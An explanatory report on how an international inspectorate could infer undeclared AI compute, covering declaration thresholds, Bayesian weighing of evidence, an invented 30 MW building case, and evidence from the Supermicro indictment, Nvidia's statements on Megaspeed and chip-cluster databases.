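# Weighing evidence of undeclared AI compute for international verification

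## What counts as undeclared AI compute, and why it must be inferred

Undeclared AI compute is AI hardware that its holder has not declared, even though an international agreement requires it. "Compute" means computing power, which in practice refers to AI chips or clusters of them. These are specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large models. The term applies only when the chips exist and someone has a duty to declare them.

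No agreement limiting AI in this way is in force, and no international body has a mandate to check one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements and found that they rely mostly on controlling hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a largely physical argument for starting with hardware. Frontier models need huge numbers of chips, which fill buildings and draw power, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors can also count chips, which they can't do with data and algorithms because those can be copied freely.

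### Declarations and thresholds

A declaration is a report that an owner or user of chips files with the verification body, a still hypothetical international inspectorate that would judge whether such reports are true and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest version of the ownership declaration. It is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the most advanced AI development halted. Each state would have 120 days to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above a set size, with serial numbers where they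 exist. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

That set size is the threshold, and it varies by orders of magnitude between proposals. Scher and colleagues put it at the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025. Baker and colleagues have thousands of chips in mind but think a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set no threshold, and the other four cap a single training run at between 10^24 and 10^27 arithmetic operations. A warehouse with 5,000 unlisted chips would therefore be a serious breach under one draft but would not have to be declared under another.

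Chips differ in speed, so a threshold needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard in AI data centres in 2024. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits gives a rating that can be compared across number formats. The H100's rating is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so a chip rated at 31,648 counts as two H100-equivalents, and 6,000 such chips count as 12,000. The unit does not measure memory, which also matters for training, so the draft treaty sets a separate memory limit.

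Whether an owner exceeds a compute threshold also depends on which chips are added together. If the threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents, an owner with 12,000 split evenly between two cities exceeds it only if both sites are counted together. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work jointly over a network, and they forbid owners to split a cluster to escape the rule. Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity runs them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on finding secret data centres.

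### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing. If a state lists nine data centres and inspectors find exactly the listed chips at all nine, the declaration is correct, but the state may still be running a tenth data centre somewhere else. The nine visits might turn up a hint of it, such as a gap in a run of serial numbers, but they cannot establish whether the declaration is complete, because that also depends on what is in the buildings the inspectors did not visit.

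The verification body has to infer undeclared compute from traces. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detecting hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds are lowered, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and employs fewer people who might reveal it. Public knowledge of where chips are is limited even without concealment. They report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

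Inspectors also could not visit suspected sites at will. Under the draft treaty, a "challenge inspection" of a suspected undeclared site requires credible information and the agreement of every member of an executive council, initially the United States and China. No country would receive more than 20 such inspections a year. The inference that a site holds undeclared compute therefore has to come before the visit and be strong enough to justify it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for any of this does not currently exist.

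### What undeclared compute is not

Baker and colleagues break the whole task of verification into four subgoals, which help to keep neighbouring problems apart:

- **1.A** The declared uses of chips really took place as declared.
- **1.B** Those uses obey the rules.
- **2.A** Nobody is making undeclared large-scale use of declared clusters.
- **2.B** There are no undeclared clusters, either inside known data centres or standing alone.

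Undeclared compute is the subject of 2.B. The paper adds that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a state that intends to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Perfect monitoring of declared sites would therefore push such a state towards undeclared ones.

The problem most similar to undeclared compute is undeclared use of a declared cluster (subgoal 2.A). In that case, the verification body knows where the chips are but doubts the account of what they did. It can install power meters, tap the network between chips or re-run a sample of the work, none of which it can do at a site it has not found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms, also lists the methods for finding covert projects separately from those for checking declared chips. The two problems are harder to separate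 when a declared site has a locked hall full of undeclared chips, but the hall counts as an undeclared cluster even if inspectors regularly pass it.

Smuggling chips breaks a national export law, such as the American controls on sales to China, but whether the chips are undeclared compute depends on the agreement and on what their owners do next. Scher and colleagues think it likely that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. If the owners register these chips when the agreement takes effect, they become declared compute. If the chips sit in clusters below the threshold, nobody has to list them. Chips that a company bought legally are also undeclared compute if they belong on the register and are not there. Proof of smuggling shows that chips have left the ordinary sales records, which makes concealment easier, but it does not by itself prove a breach of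 the agreement.

A company can also train a model on chips rented in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board names as a way around controls that depend on where hardware is. The duty to declare falls on whoever holds the chips. If the host country has joined the agreement, its declaration should list the cluster, and the open question is what the tenant did with it, which is 2.A again. If the host has not joined, there may be no duty to declare, and the tenant's own government can file a correct and complete declaration while the training happens elsewhere. Baker and colleagues count the participation of every state that hosts large clusters among the unsolved problems, and better analysis of evidence will not solve it.

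### The evidence and how it moves a judgement

The verification body would have four classes of evidence. Primary disclosures come from the people responsible for the chips or the building, and include declarations, company filings, planning permits and court papers. Commercial databases are collections that firms compile and sell, such as customs records and lists of data centres. The third class is press reports, and the fourth is the body's own inferences, such as an estimate of a building's power use from a satellite photograph. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images and open sources as supplements, less robust than monitoring devices on the chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. That ranking is fair for a mature system, but a new inspectorate would probably spend much of its time on satellite images and open sources, because devices on declared chips don't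 help find undeclared ones and it can't count on a whistleblower coming forward.

Two ideas from probability describe how an item of evidence changes a judgement. The prior probability is how likely a hypothesis is before considering that evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a country has 100 large buildings with a heavy, steady power load, and 5 of them house undeclared AI clusters. For a building picked at random the prior probability is 5%. Now someone sees lorries bringing computer racks to the building at night. Suppose this happens at 4 of the 5 AI sites (80%) and at 19 of the other 95 buildings (20%). The likelihood ratio is 80 / 20 = 4. Of the 23 buildings with night deliveries, 4 hold hidden clusters, so the probability has risen from 5% to about 17%. The general rule works with odds:

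odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here, multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 20 to 95, which is the same 17%. The evidence is four times as likely at a site with undeclared compute, but this building probably has none, because buildings without it are so much more common. If 90% of both kinds of building have a high fence, the fence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however suspicious it looks.

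In real cases, the prior is hard to set. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (MW), which is probably too low, and an American government tally of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Those mines average 75 MW, so a 30 MW mine would not be unusual. Nobody has a count of undeclared AI clusters, so the prior for that hypothesis is a judgement about the state in question, and two honest analysts may choose very different priors.

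### An invented case

One made-up example will serve to try out the methods for grading and combining evidence. An agreement requires states to declare every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is the tier that Scher and colleagues would register first, and roughly the smallest size that satellites can be relied on to reveal when nobody is hiding it. In one member state a building that draws about 30 MW is missing from the list. The verification body has no meter on the building. It has five items:

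1. The state says that the building is a cryptocurrency mine.
2. A trade database shows a shell company importing chips worth 12,000 H100-equivalents into the country, destination unknown.
3. A newspaper cites one unnamed official who says that AI is being trained in the building.
4. A second newspaper repeats the story.
5. The body's own analysts estimate a power draw of 25 to 40 MW from cooling equipment visible by satellite.

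It considers four hypotheses:

- **A** The building houses an undeclared AI cluster above the threshold.
- **B** It is a cryptocurrency mine.
- **C** It is an ordinary data centre, for web hosting or storage.
- **D** It houses an AI cluster below the threshold.

Only A is a breach. A building with mixed uses belongs under A if its AI chips exceed the threshold, and under D if it holds a smaller AI cluster. The case leaves out smelters, paper mills and other heavy users of steady power, which a real inspectorate would also have to rule out.

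The numbers are not meant to fit together neatly. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW. At that rate, 30 MW would run about 30,000, three times the threshold, while the 12,000 in the trade database would use only 12 MW. Even if every imported chip went into this building, more than half of its power would go to something else. D has a similar gap, because fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents should need less than 10 MW. Either most of the building is used for other work or its chips are old and inefficient.

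## Declarations, filings and court papers

In the invented case, the state says that its 30 MW building is a cryptocurrency mine. The state is best placed to know what is in the building, but it also has the most to lose if the building holds AI chips.

A primary disclosure is a document or formal statement from someone who took part in the events it describes or has an official duty to establish them. Court papers fit this definition less neatly than declarations, permits and company filings do, because prosecutors take no part in shipping servers. But prosecutors can seize the records of people who do, and question those people under threat of punishment.

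The term "primary source" tends to conflate how directly a source observed or controlled a fact (its closeness) with how much the source stands to gain or lose from what others believe about that fact (its interest). The owner of a hidden cluster has a high degree of closeness and a strong interest. A rival government may have a strong interest without any closeness. An electrician who wired the data hall was close to the fact but may not care who knows it.

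How close a source is also depends on which fact is at issue. Nvidia, whose chips fill most AI data centres, should know how many it has sold, but it may not know where those chips are three years later.

### The case for preferring primary sources

The usual advice to prefer primary sources rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The source knows the fact in question.
2. The source has reason to tell the truth about it.
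3. The document supports the conclusion that the reader draws from it.

If all three hold, a second-hand account can add little except mistakes. But any of them can fail while the other two hold.

An honest source can be wrong because it lacks information. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was asked in the US Senate about the companies that rent computing power at the end of this chain, he replied that they were not Nvidia's customers. A government may similarly lack information about clusters on its territory that private firms own, so its declaration can be wrong even if no one in the government lied.

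A source can also know the truth and have good reason to hide it. A company that buys servers to pass on to a forbidden customer will still sign a form naming itself as the final user. The same doubt applies to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's disclosures about its chips. A developer seeking investors or subsidies has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate how much compute it has.

A failure of the third premise is the hardest to notice, because the document may be accurate. A permit for a data centre is good evidence that the permit was granted, but weaker evidence that the centre was built. Similarly, "We have no evidence of diversion" may accurately describe what a company has in its files. A reader who takes it to mean that no diversion happened infers more than the company claimed.

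### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American maker of AI servers. The prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw (a co-founder and board member), Ruei-Tsang Chang (a manager in Taiwan) and Ting-Wei Sun (a broker) of conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. The company is not a defendant.

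According to the Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", paid Supermicro roughly $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction. Headlines usually give that figure as the size of the scheme, but it covers all the servers Company-1 bought, not just those diverted to China. The release values the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, at no less than $510 million. Prosecutors allege that large quantities went to China over the life of the scheme but give no total, so the charges are compatible with any amount between $510 million and roughly $2.5 billion.

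The range from $510 million to $2.5 billion is wide when converted into chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts the price of 16 high-end chips at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the low figure buys about 16,000 chips and the high figure about 80,000. Prices vary by model, so these counts are rough, but with a reporting threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low figure would buy enough hardware for one reportable cluster and the high figure enough for eight. Estimates of total chip smuggling into China that build on this indictment therefore depend on which figure they use.

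Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, because people rarely confess to serious crimes that never happened, although they do plead guilty in the hope of a shorter sentence. It does not establish what Liaw did, and it may not confirm every figure in the charges. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027, four months later than first planned. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

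In August 2026, Supermicro said that an investigation led by independent directors, with an outside law firm and forensic accountants, had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling scheme or that the company had sold restricted products to banned buyers. The team examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

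Both findings could be true even if every server were in China. Liaw had left the company by then, so "current" managers did not include him. The buyer on the invoices was a firm in Southeast Asia, so Supermicro may have sold nothing to a banned customer even if Company-1 sent everything on. The directors had access to the company's records, but they addressed what the managers knew, and a verification body would want to know where the servers went.

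### Plans for data centres in the desert

Planning papers have a different weakness, which is that they may not show how a company will get the chips it plans to install. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres, mostly in the deserts of Xinjiang and Qinghai in western China. Its reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, which named the chips but did not explain how the companies would get them.

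An investment approval means that officials have allowed a project to go ahead, and a tender means that a buyer has invited offers, but neither requires anyone to have any chips. After approval, the developer still has to raise the money, put up the building, find a seller willing to break American law, and take delivery before the cluster can run. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the approved projects get built and that half of those obtain the chips they named. If the projects are of similar size, the 115,000 planned chips become about 35,000 installed ones. The approvals contain nothing that would help an analyst estimate the real percentages.

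Unlike a declaration, the papers were written for local officials and suppliers, so they are less likely to contain a lie meant to deceive foreign inspectors. A developer may well have named the most impressive chips on the market to win approval, but nobody trying to hide a cluster from Washington would list banned hardware in a public tender.

These documents also show inspectors where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rate of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a full build-out would need about 115 MW, which is hard to hide in a desert. If an agreement required states to declare sites under construction, an approved project missing from the list would immediately justify a written question to the government, but not a finding that it possesses undeclared compute.

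### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

A statement against interest is one that harms the person who makes it. For example, a chip seller whose products are reaching a forbidden country might admit it 10% of the time and deny it 90% of the time. A seller with no such problem might wrongly admit it 0.5% of the time and deny it 99.5% of the time. An admission would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 / 0.5 = 20 in favour of smuggling. A denial would have a ratio of 90 / 99.5, or about 0.9, which hardly changes the odds.

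The same reasoning applies to the state's account of its building in the invented case. The state would probably call the building a cryptocurrency mine if it were one (B) or if it housed a hidden large AI cluster (A), so the claim does little to distinguish between those two. The claim is evidence against an ordinary data centre (C) and an AI cluster below the threshold (D), because a state with either would have no obvious reason to call it a mine.

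Nvidia's denials were weak evidence. In May 2025 Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons and that customers police themselves. Neither point was an observation of where any chip had gone, and in the same interview he spoke against limits on American exports. If the prosecutors in the Supermicro case are right, he said this near the end of the few weeks in which $510 million of servers went to China. They say a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on, which the weight of the newest systems did nothing to prevent.

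Nvidia was more specific about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought billions of dollars of its technology for data centres serving Chinese clients. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia put the firm on a no-sell list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Four months later, Nvidia told reporters that it had fully vetted Megaspeed and confirmed that no chips were being diverted. In October 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. On 1 December, according to lawmakers, he told House investigators that he did not recall how many Nvidia had sold to the firm. The New York Times' *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang's testimony* (2026) compares these statements.

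Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR describes this as his first public acknowledgement that the chips had been smuggled into China. The statement reversed a position the company had long defended, and it is good evidence that some smuggling happened.

Huang's admission is weaker evidence than the ratio of 20 suggests. By December 2026 one of the Supermicro defendants had pleaded guilty, so a flat denial would have hurt Huang more than an admission. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also quotes him placing the leak far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". Such an admission does Nvidia little harm, because it puts the blame on other firms.

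The admission was also general. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, and a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The number of diverted chips, which a verification body would need, was not disclosed, as Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

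AP adds that Huang had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with a top Megaspeed executive. An assessor who listed Nvidia's interests in 2025 from its accounts and lobbying would have missed that relationship.

### Penalties, audits and the right to inspect

A declaration is stronger evidence when lying in it is risky. Suppose that the prior probability that a company holds undeclared chips is 20%, and that every honest company files a clean declaration. If 95 of every 100 cheating companies would also file one, a clean declaration lowers the probability only to about 19%. If the threat of punishment reduces that number to 40, a clean declaration lowers the probability to about 9%. Even a large penalty will deter few companies from lying unless they expect to get caught.

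Penalties for lying affect how people word their statements as well as whether the statements are true. In a statement for the House on 1 December, Huang denied, as far as he knew, that Megaspeed had diverted any chips to China. His written statement to the Senate for 3 December reads "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that proof of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version. Huang's reasons for the change are not public, but any witness who fears a charge of lying has a motive to state what he believed instead of what happened. Inspectors should therefore write the declaration form themselves and ask for chip counts and addresses instead of beliefs.

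Penalizing only knowing lies gives companies a reason to avoid learning the truth. American export rules deal with this by defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, which investigators may infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren cited that definition in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) when they asked whether Nvidia's assurances had been materially false. An AI agreement would need a similar rule. It would also need penalties that work on governments, which can't be imprisoned, and the obvious candidate is loss of access to new chips.

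Audits help to the extent that the auditor picks the sample and follows the goods beyond the first buyer. Supermicro commissioned a review in 2024, when, according to prosecutors, the scheme was running. The investigators examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. Gerut does not report how they chose the 11. If 5% of a company's transactions were diversions, a random sample of 11 would miss all of them 57% of the time (0.95^11). Even if the sample included a diverted shipment, forged paperwork could hide the diversion.

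A refusal to allow inspection would be stronger evidence from a state that has agreed to inspections than from a private customer, because the state has fewer innocent reasons to refuse. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had checked servers at Megaspeed, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months, and had come to feel that the firm "didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Nvidia's only sanction was to stop selling, and McGuire cites reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers.

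Even a completed visit may prove little. According to the Department of Justice, the Supermicro defendants filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. Before a visit by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. Security cameras filmed them doing this. Banks and Warren want officials to verify end users in person, but an official who only counted boxes and read labels could still have mistaken the dummies for real servers. An inspection that switched on randomly selected machines, with little or no notice, would be much harder to fake.

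### What each document can establish

| Document | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the holder has committed itself to, in a form that inspectors can check and a penalty can attach to | That the list is complete |
| Planning permit or tender | That somebody intended a project of a certain size, at a certain place and date | That anyone built it or obtained the chips |
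| Securities filing | What a company spent or earned, with legal liability to investors if the figures are false | Where the hardware is. Sales to Company-1 are real revenue wherever the servers went |
| Indictment | Which people, dates, methods and amounts prosecutors believe they can prove | That the allegations are true, or that they cover everything that happened |
| Court judgment | That named defendants committed a particular offence, after a chance to contest the evidence | Where the chips are now. An acquittal does not show that no chips moved |

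The most trustworthy documents, such as court judgments, are also the last to become available. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, the charges came in March 2026, and a verdict on Liaw cannot come before March 2027. An inspectorate that waited for a judgment would start looking for the servers after they had been in use for years.

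## Commercial databases and press reports

Newspapers and commercial databases can reveal hidden chips years before a court does. In the invented case, they supply three of the five items of evidence, the import record and the two newspaper stories. Reporters and database compilers have rarely seen the chips themselves, so an analyst has to find out who has.

### How a list of AI clusters is made

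Epoch AI publishes its GPU Clusters dataset and the method behind it, so outsiders can see how an entry gets onto the list. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that they searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", took the clusters mentioned in the results, and added entries from existing supercomputer lists. They then looked up each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. This gave them 501 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones.

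The dataset's main sources were company announcements, the Top500 (a voluntary ranking of supercomputers), and Epoch AI's own list of notable AI models. All three over-represent owners who want attention. The dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs that Epoch AI knew of, but only about 10% of the computing power of all AI chips produced.

According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the database includes a cluster only if it is on one continuous campus and, if it started up after 2024, is equivalent to at least 1,000 H100s. That cutoff is low enough for an agreement with a threshold of 10,000, but too high for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would cover clusters of 16 chips. The database also gives large upgrades their own entries, linked to the old ones. If an owner expands from 10,000 chips to 15,000, anyone who adds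 up the rows without checking the links will count 25,000.

Many of the figures are calculations. When Epoch AI can't find a published figure for a cluster's power draw, it uses a formula:

power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The factor of 1.82 allows for other equipment in and around the servers, and PUE (power usage effectiveness) allows for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. With a PUE of 1.14, the 2023 average for specialised AI data centres, 10,000 H100s need about 14.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's rate was lower, at 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps because newer chips do more work per watt. In the invented case, if the 12,000 imported chips are actual H100s, they would use about 17 MW, more than half of the building's power, instead of 12 MW.

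Epoch AI sometimes estimates a cluster's performance from its power capacity when it doesn't know which chips the cluster uses. An entry's power and performance figures may therefore agree only because Epoch AI calculated one from the other.

Each entry also has a certainty label, which shows how likely Epoch AI thinks it is that the cluster exists roughly as described. The version Epoch AI recommends for download leaves out clusters known only from low-certainty rumours, and Pilz and colleagues based their main analysis on 389 high-certainty systems confirmed to be running. Those exclusions are sensible for measuring trends, but a verification body would also want the rumours, because a hidden cluster would probably first appear as one.

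### What the list leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster capacity as of March 2025. It compared the dataset's total computing power with public estimates of chip production and sales, so the world total is also an estimate. Coverage varies widely by company, from 43% for Meta to 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. The dataset includes between 20% and 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, whose deployment Google rarely publicises.

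This makes scaling up from the list an unreliable way to estimate a particular owner's total. If the list shows 3,000 chips for a company, dividing by the average coverage of 15% gives an estimate of 20,000. The estimate would be about 7,000 if the company is as open as Meta, and 30,000 if it discloses as little as Amazon. An owner trying to hide chips would presumably disclose even less.

For China, the coverage figure depends heavily on what Epoch AI compares its dataset with. The dataset includes only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale there, but between 10% and 20% of total Chinese computing power as a market research firm estimates it. Epoch AI also withholds the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit. It did this to protect its sources, after reports that attention from American think tanks was making Chinese organisations less open.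 As a result, clusters of 9,600 and 14,000 chips both appear as 10,000, and a reader can't tell which of them exceeds a threshold of 10,000. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data. An inspectorate would face the same dilemma, because if it published what it learned from a tender document, the next tender might not name any chips.

Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one that tracks individual data centres, partly by satellite. The old dataset's page still gives the estimate from March 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report a newer figure of 15%, but it counts chips located at large sites, so comparing the two does not show whether coverage has improved.

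Comparing the dataset with production totals tests how much is missing, but not whether a listed cluster holds the chips attributed to it. Testing that would require visiting a random sample of the listed sites and counting the chips.

### Customs records and private models

Customs-record services such as ImportGenius compile shipping and import records and sell access to them. A typical record names the importer and the supplier and gives the type, quantity and value of the goods. It is more direct evidence of hardware than a press release, because somebody had to file the form before the goods could cross a border. But the importer or its agent fills in the form, and the record doesn't show where the goods go after they cross the border.

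Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, describes an inquiry that ran into both limits. Companies had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. The ministry explains that the police could not rely on those declarations alone and needed records from the countries where the servers originated and ended up. The police say that Supermicro gave them only limited cooperation.

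Customs data are worst at revealing the illegal part of a shipment's journey, because smugglers who repack servers in unmarked boxes have no reason to name the chips on customs forms. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of the alleged Supermicro scheme were worth 38 times as much. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and expects its total to be far too low.

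Private models of the industry are harder to assess. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, sells a model of the world's data centres that, as Pilz and colleagues note, is not open to public analysis. An inspectorate could buy access, but any state it accused would be entitled to ask how SemiAnalysis arrived at its figure for a particular building, and the inspectorate might be unable to answer.

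Database vendors sell demand forecasts to investors and suppliers, who lose money when the forecasts are wrong. A vendor therefore has good reason to get the large sites of well-known companies right, but much less reason to spend a month investigating a warehouse whose owner buys nothing openly. Some customers also own shares that rise when the forecasts do. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but the analyst should note it, as with a company's own disclosures.

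### Weighing a press report

A database entry may simply repeat a press report. If a newspaper writes about a cluster of 20,000 chips and Epoch AI adds it to its database, the two agree because one copied the other. Newspapers also copy databases. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported, using records obtained through ImportGenius, that a subsidiary of the Singapore firm Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. An analyst who has both the article and those records has one source for the purchases, although the reporters added evidence of their own by visiting Megaspeed's office, where they found two employees.

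Press reports that repeat other reports also introduce errors. International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion of contracts with Nvidia, but the URL of the Reuters story it links to describes deals with a unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba and a firm linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. If some of those contracts were with suppliers and others with customers, the total may count the same servers twice. An estimate of chip numbers based on the $13.3 billion should start from the Reuters article or, better, the company documents it cites.

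The most useful press reports describe documents that others can check. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan filings in which a Chinese company offered a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as collateral, as summarised in TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center*. The filings gave the rack's serial number and placed it at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. A search for the serial number in a public warranty database showed that the maker was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought the rack. Within days it said the rack was a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

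Gigabyte's answer is good evidence that the serial number belongs to a real rack that was meant for Malaysia. An article based only on an unnamed official would not have given Gigabyte such a specific claim to answer. The claim that the rack is in Shanghai still depends on the loan filing. A borrower has a motive to exaggerate its collateral, but a bank lending $14 million against a single rack has a strong reason to inspect it.

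The weight of an unnamed source's claim depends on what the source was in a position to know. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays an account of a call between Nvidia's general counsel and a White House official from "a person familiar with the call", who may have been on the line or may have heard about it afterwards. In the invented case, the official quoted in the first newspaper may have walked through the building, or may only have read the verification body's own estimate of its power draw. If three officials all rely on the same memo, their accounts provide no more evidence than one of them would.

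The details missing from a reply quoted in a press report can be informative. "We comply with all applicable laws" is compatible with almost any set of facts, whereas a reply that gives a date, a place and a quantity can turn out to be false. An outlet's published corrections also help in assessing its reports, because they show what kinds of mistake it makes and whether it admits them.

A complaint that press coverage is inaccurate helps only if it identifies the mistake. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says that coverage of Megaspeed included inaccurate information. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that the two departments did not say which reports they meant, so a reader cannot tell which claims to reject.

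Even a transcript needs checking when a case depends on exact wording. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, warns that software produced the text and that readers should check it against the video. Only a few words separate Huang's statement of what Megaspeed did from his statement of what he believed it was doing, and an ordinary transcription error can change that many.

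### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The most widely quoted figure for its purchases, given by Thairath Online, is about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between the firm's founding in 2023 and November 2025. The figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. C4ADS repeats the $4.6 billion but credits the press for it, so its report does not confirm the number.

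Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* relays Bloomberg's summary that imports exceeded the number of chips Nvidia saw at the data centres by tens of thousands. Stanciuc adds that Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and that Bloomberg found this count 50,000 short. If both shortfalls are measured against the 136,000, Nvidia had accounted for about 86,000 chips.

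| Figure | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Purchases by a Malaysian subsidiary | ImportGenius records, through The New York Times |
| At least $4.6 billion, about 136,000 chips | Imports from 2023 to November 2025 | Customs data from two countries, through Bloomberg |
| About $787 million, at least 17,544 chips | Imports in November 2025 | Malaysian trade records, through Bloomberg |
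| $13.3 billion | Contracts | Internal company documents, through Reuters |

The first three rows all depend on customs records, so an error in how importers describe or count servers could affect all of them.

The 50,000-chip gap could have several innocent explanations. Customs forms may count boards or servers in one shipment and single chips in the next. A server that enters Indonesia and later moves to Malaysia appears as an import in both countries. If the 136,000 includes the 17,544 chips that arrived in November 2025, and Nvidia made its count before then, timing alone would explain about 35% of the gap.

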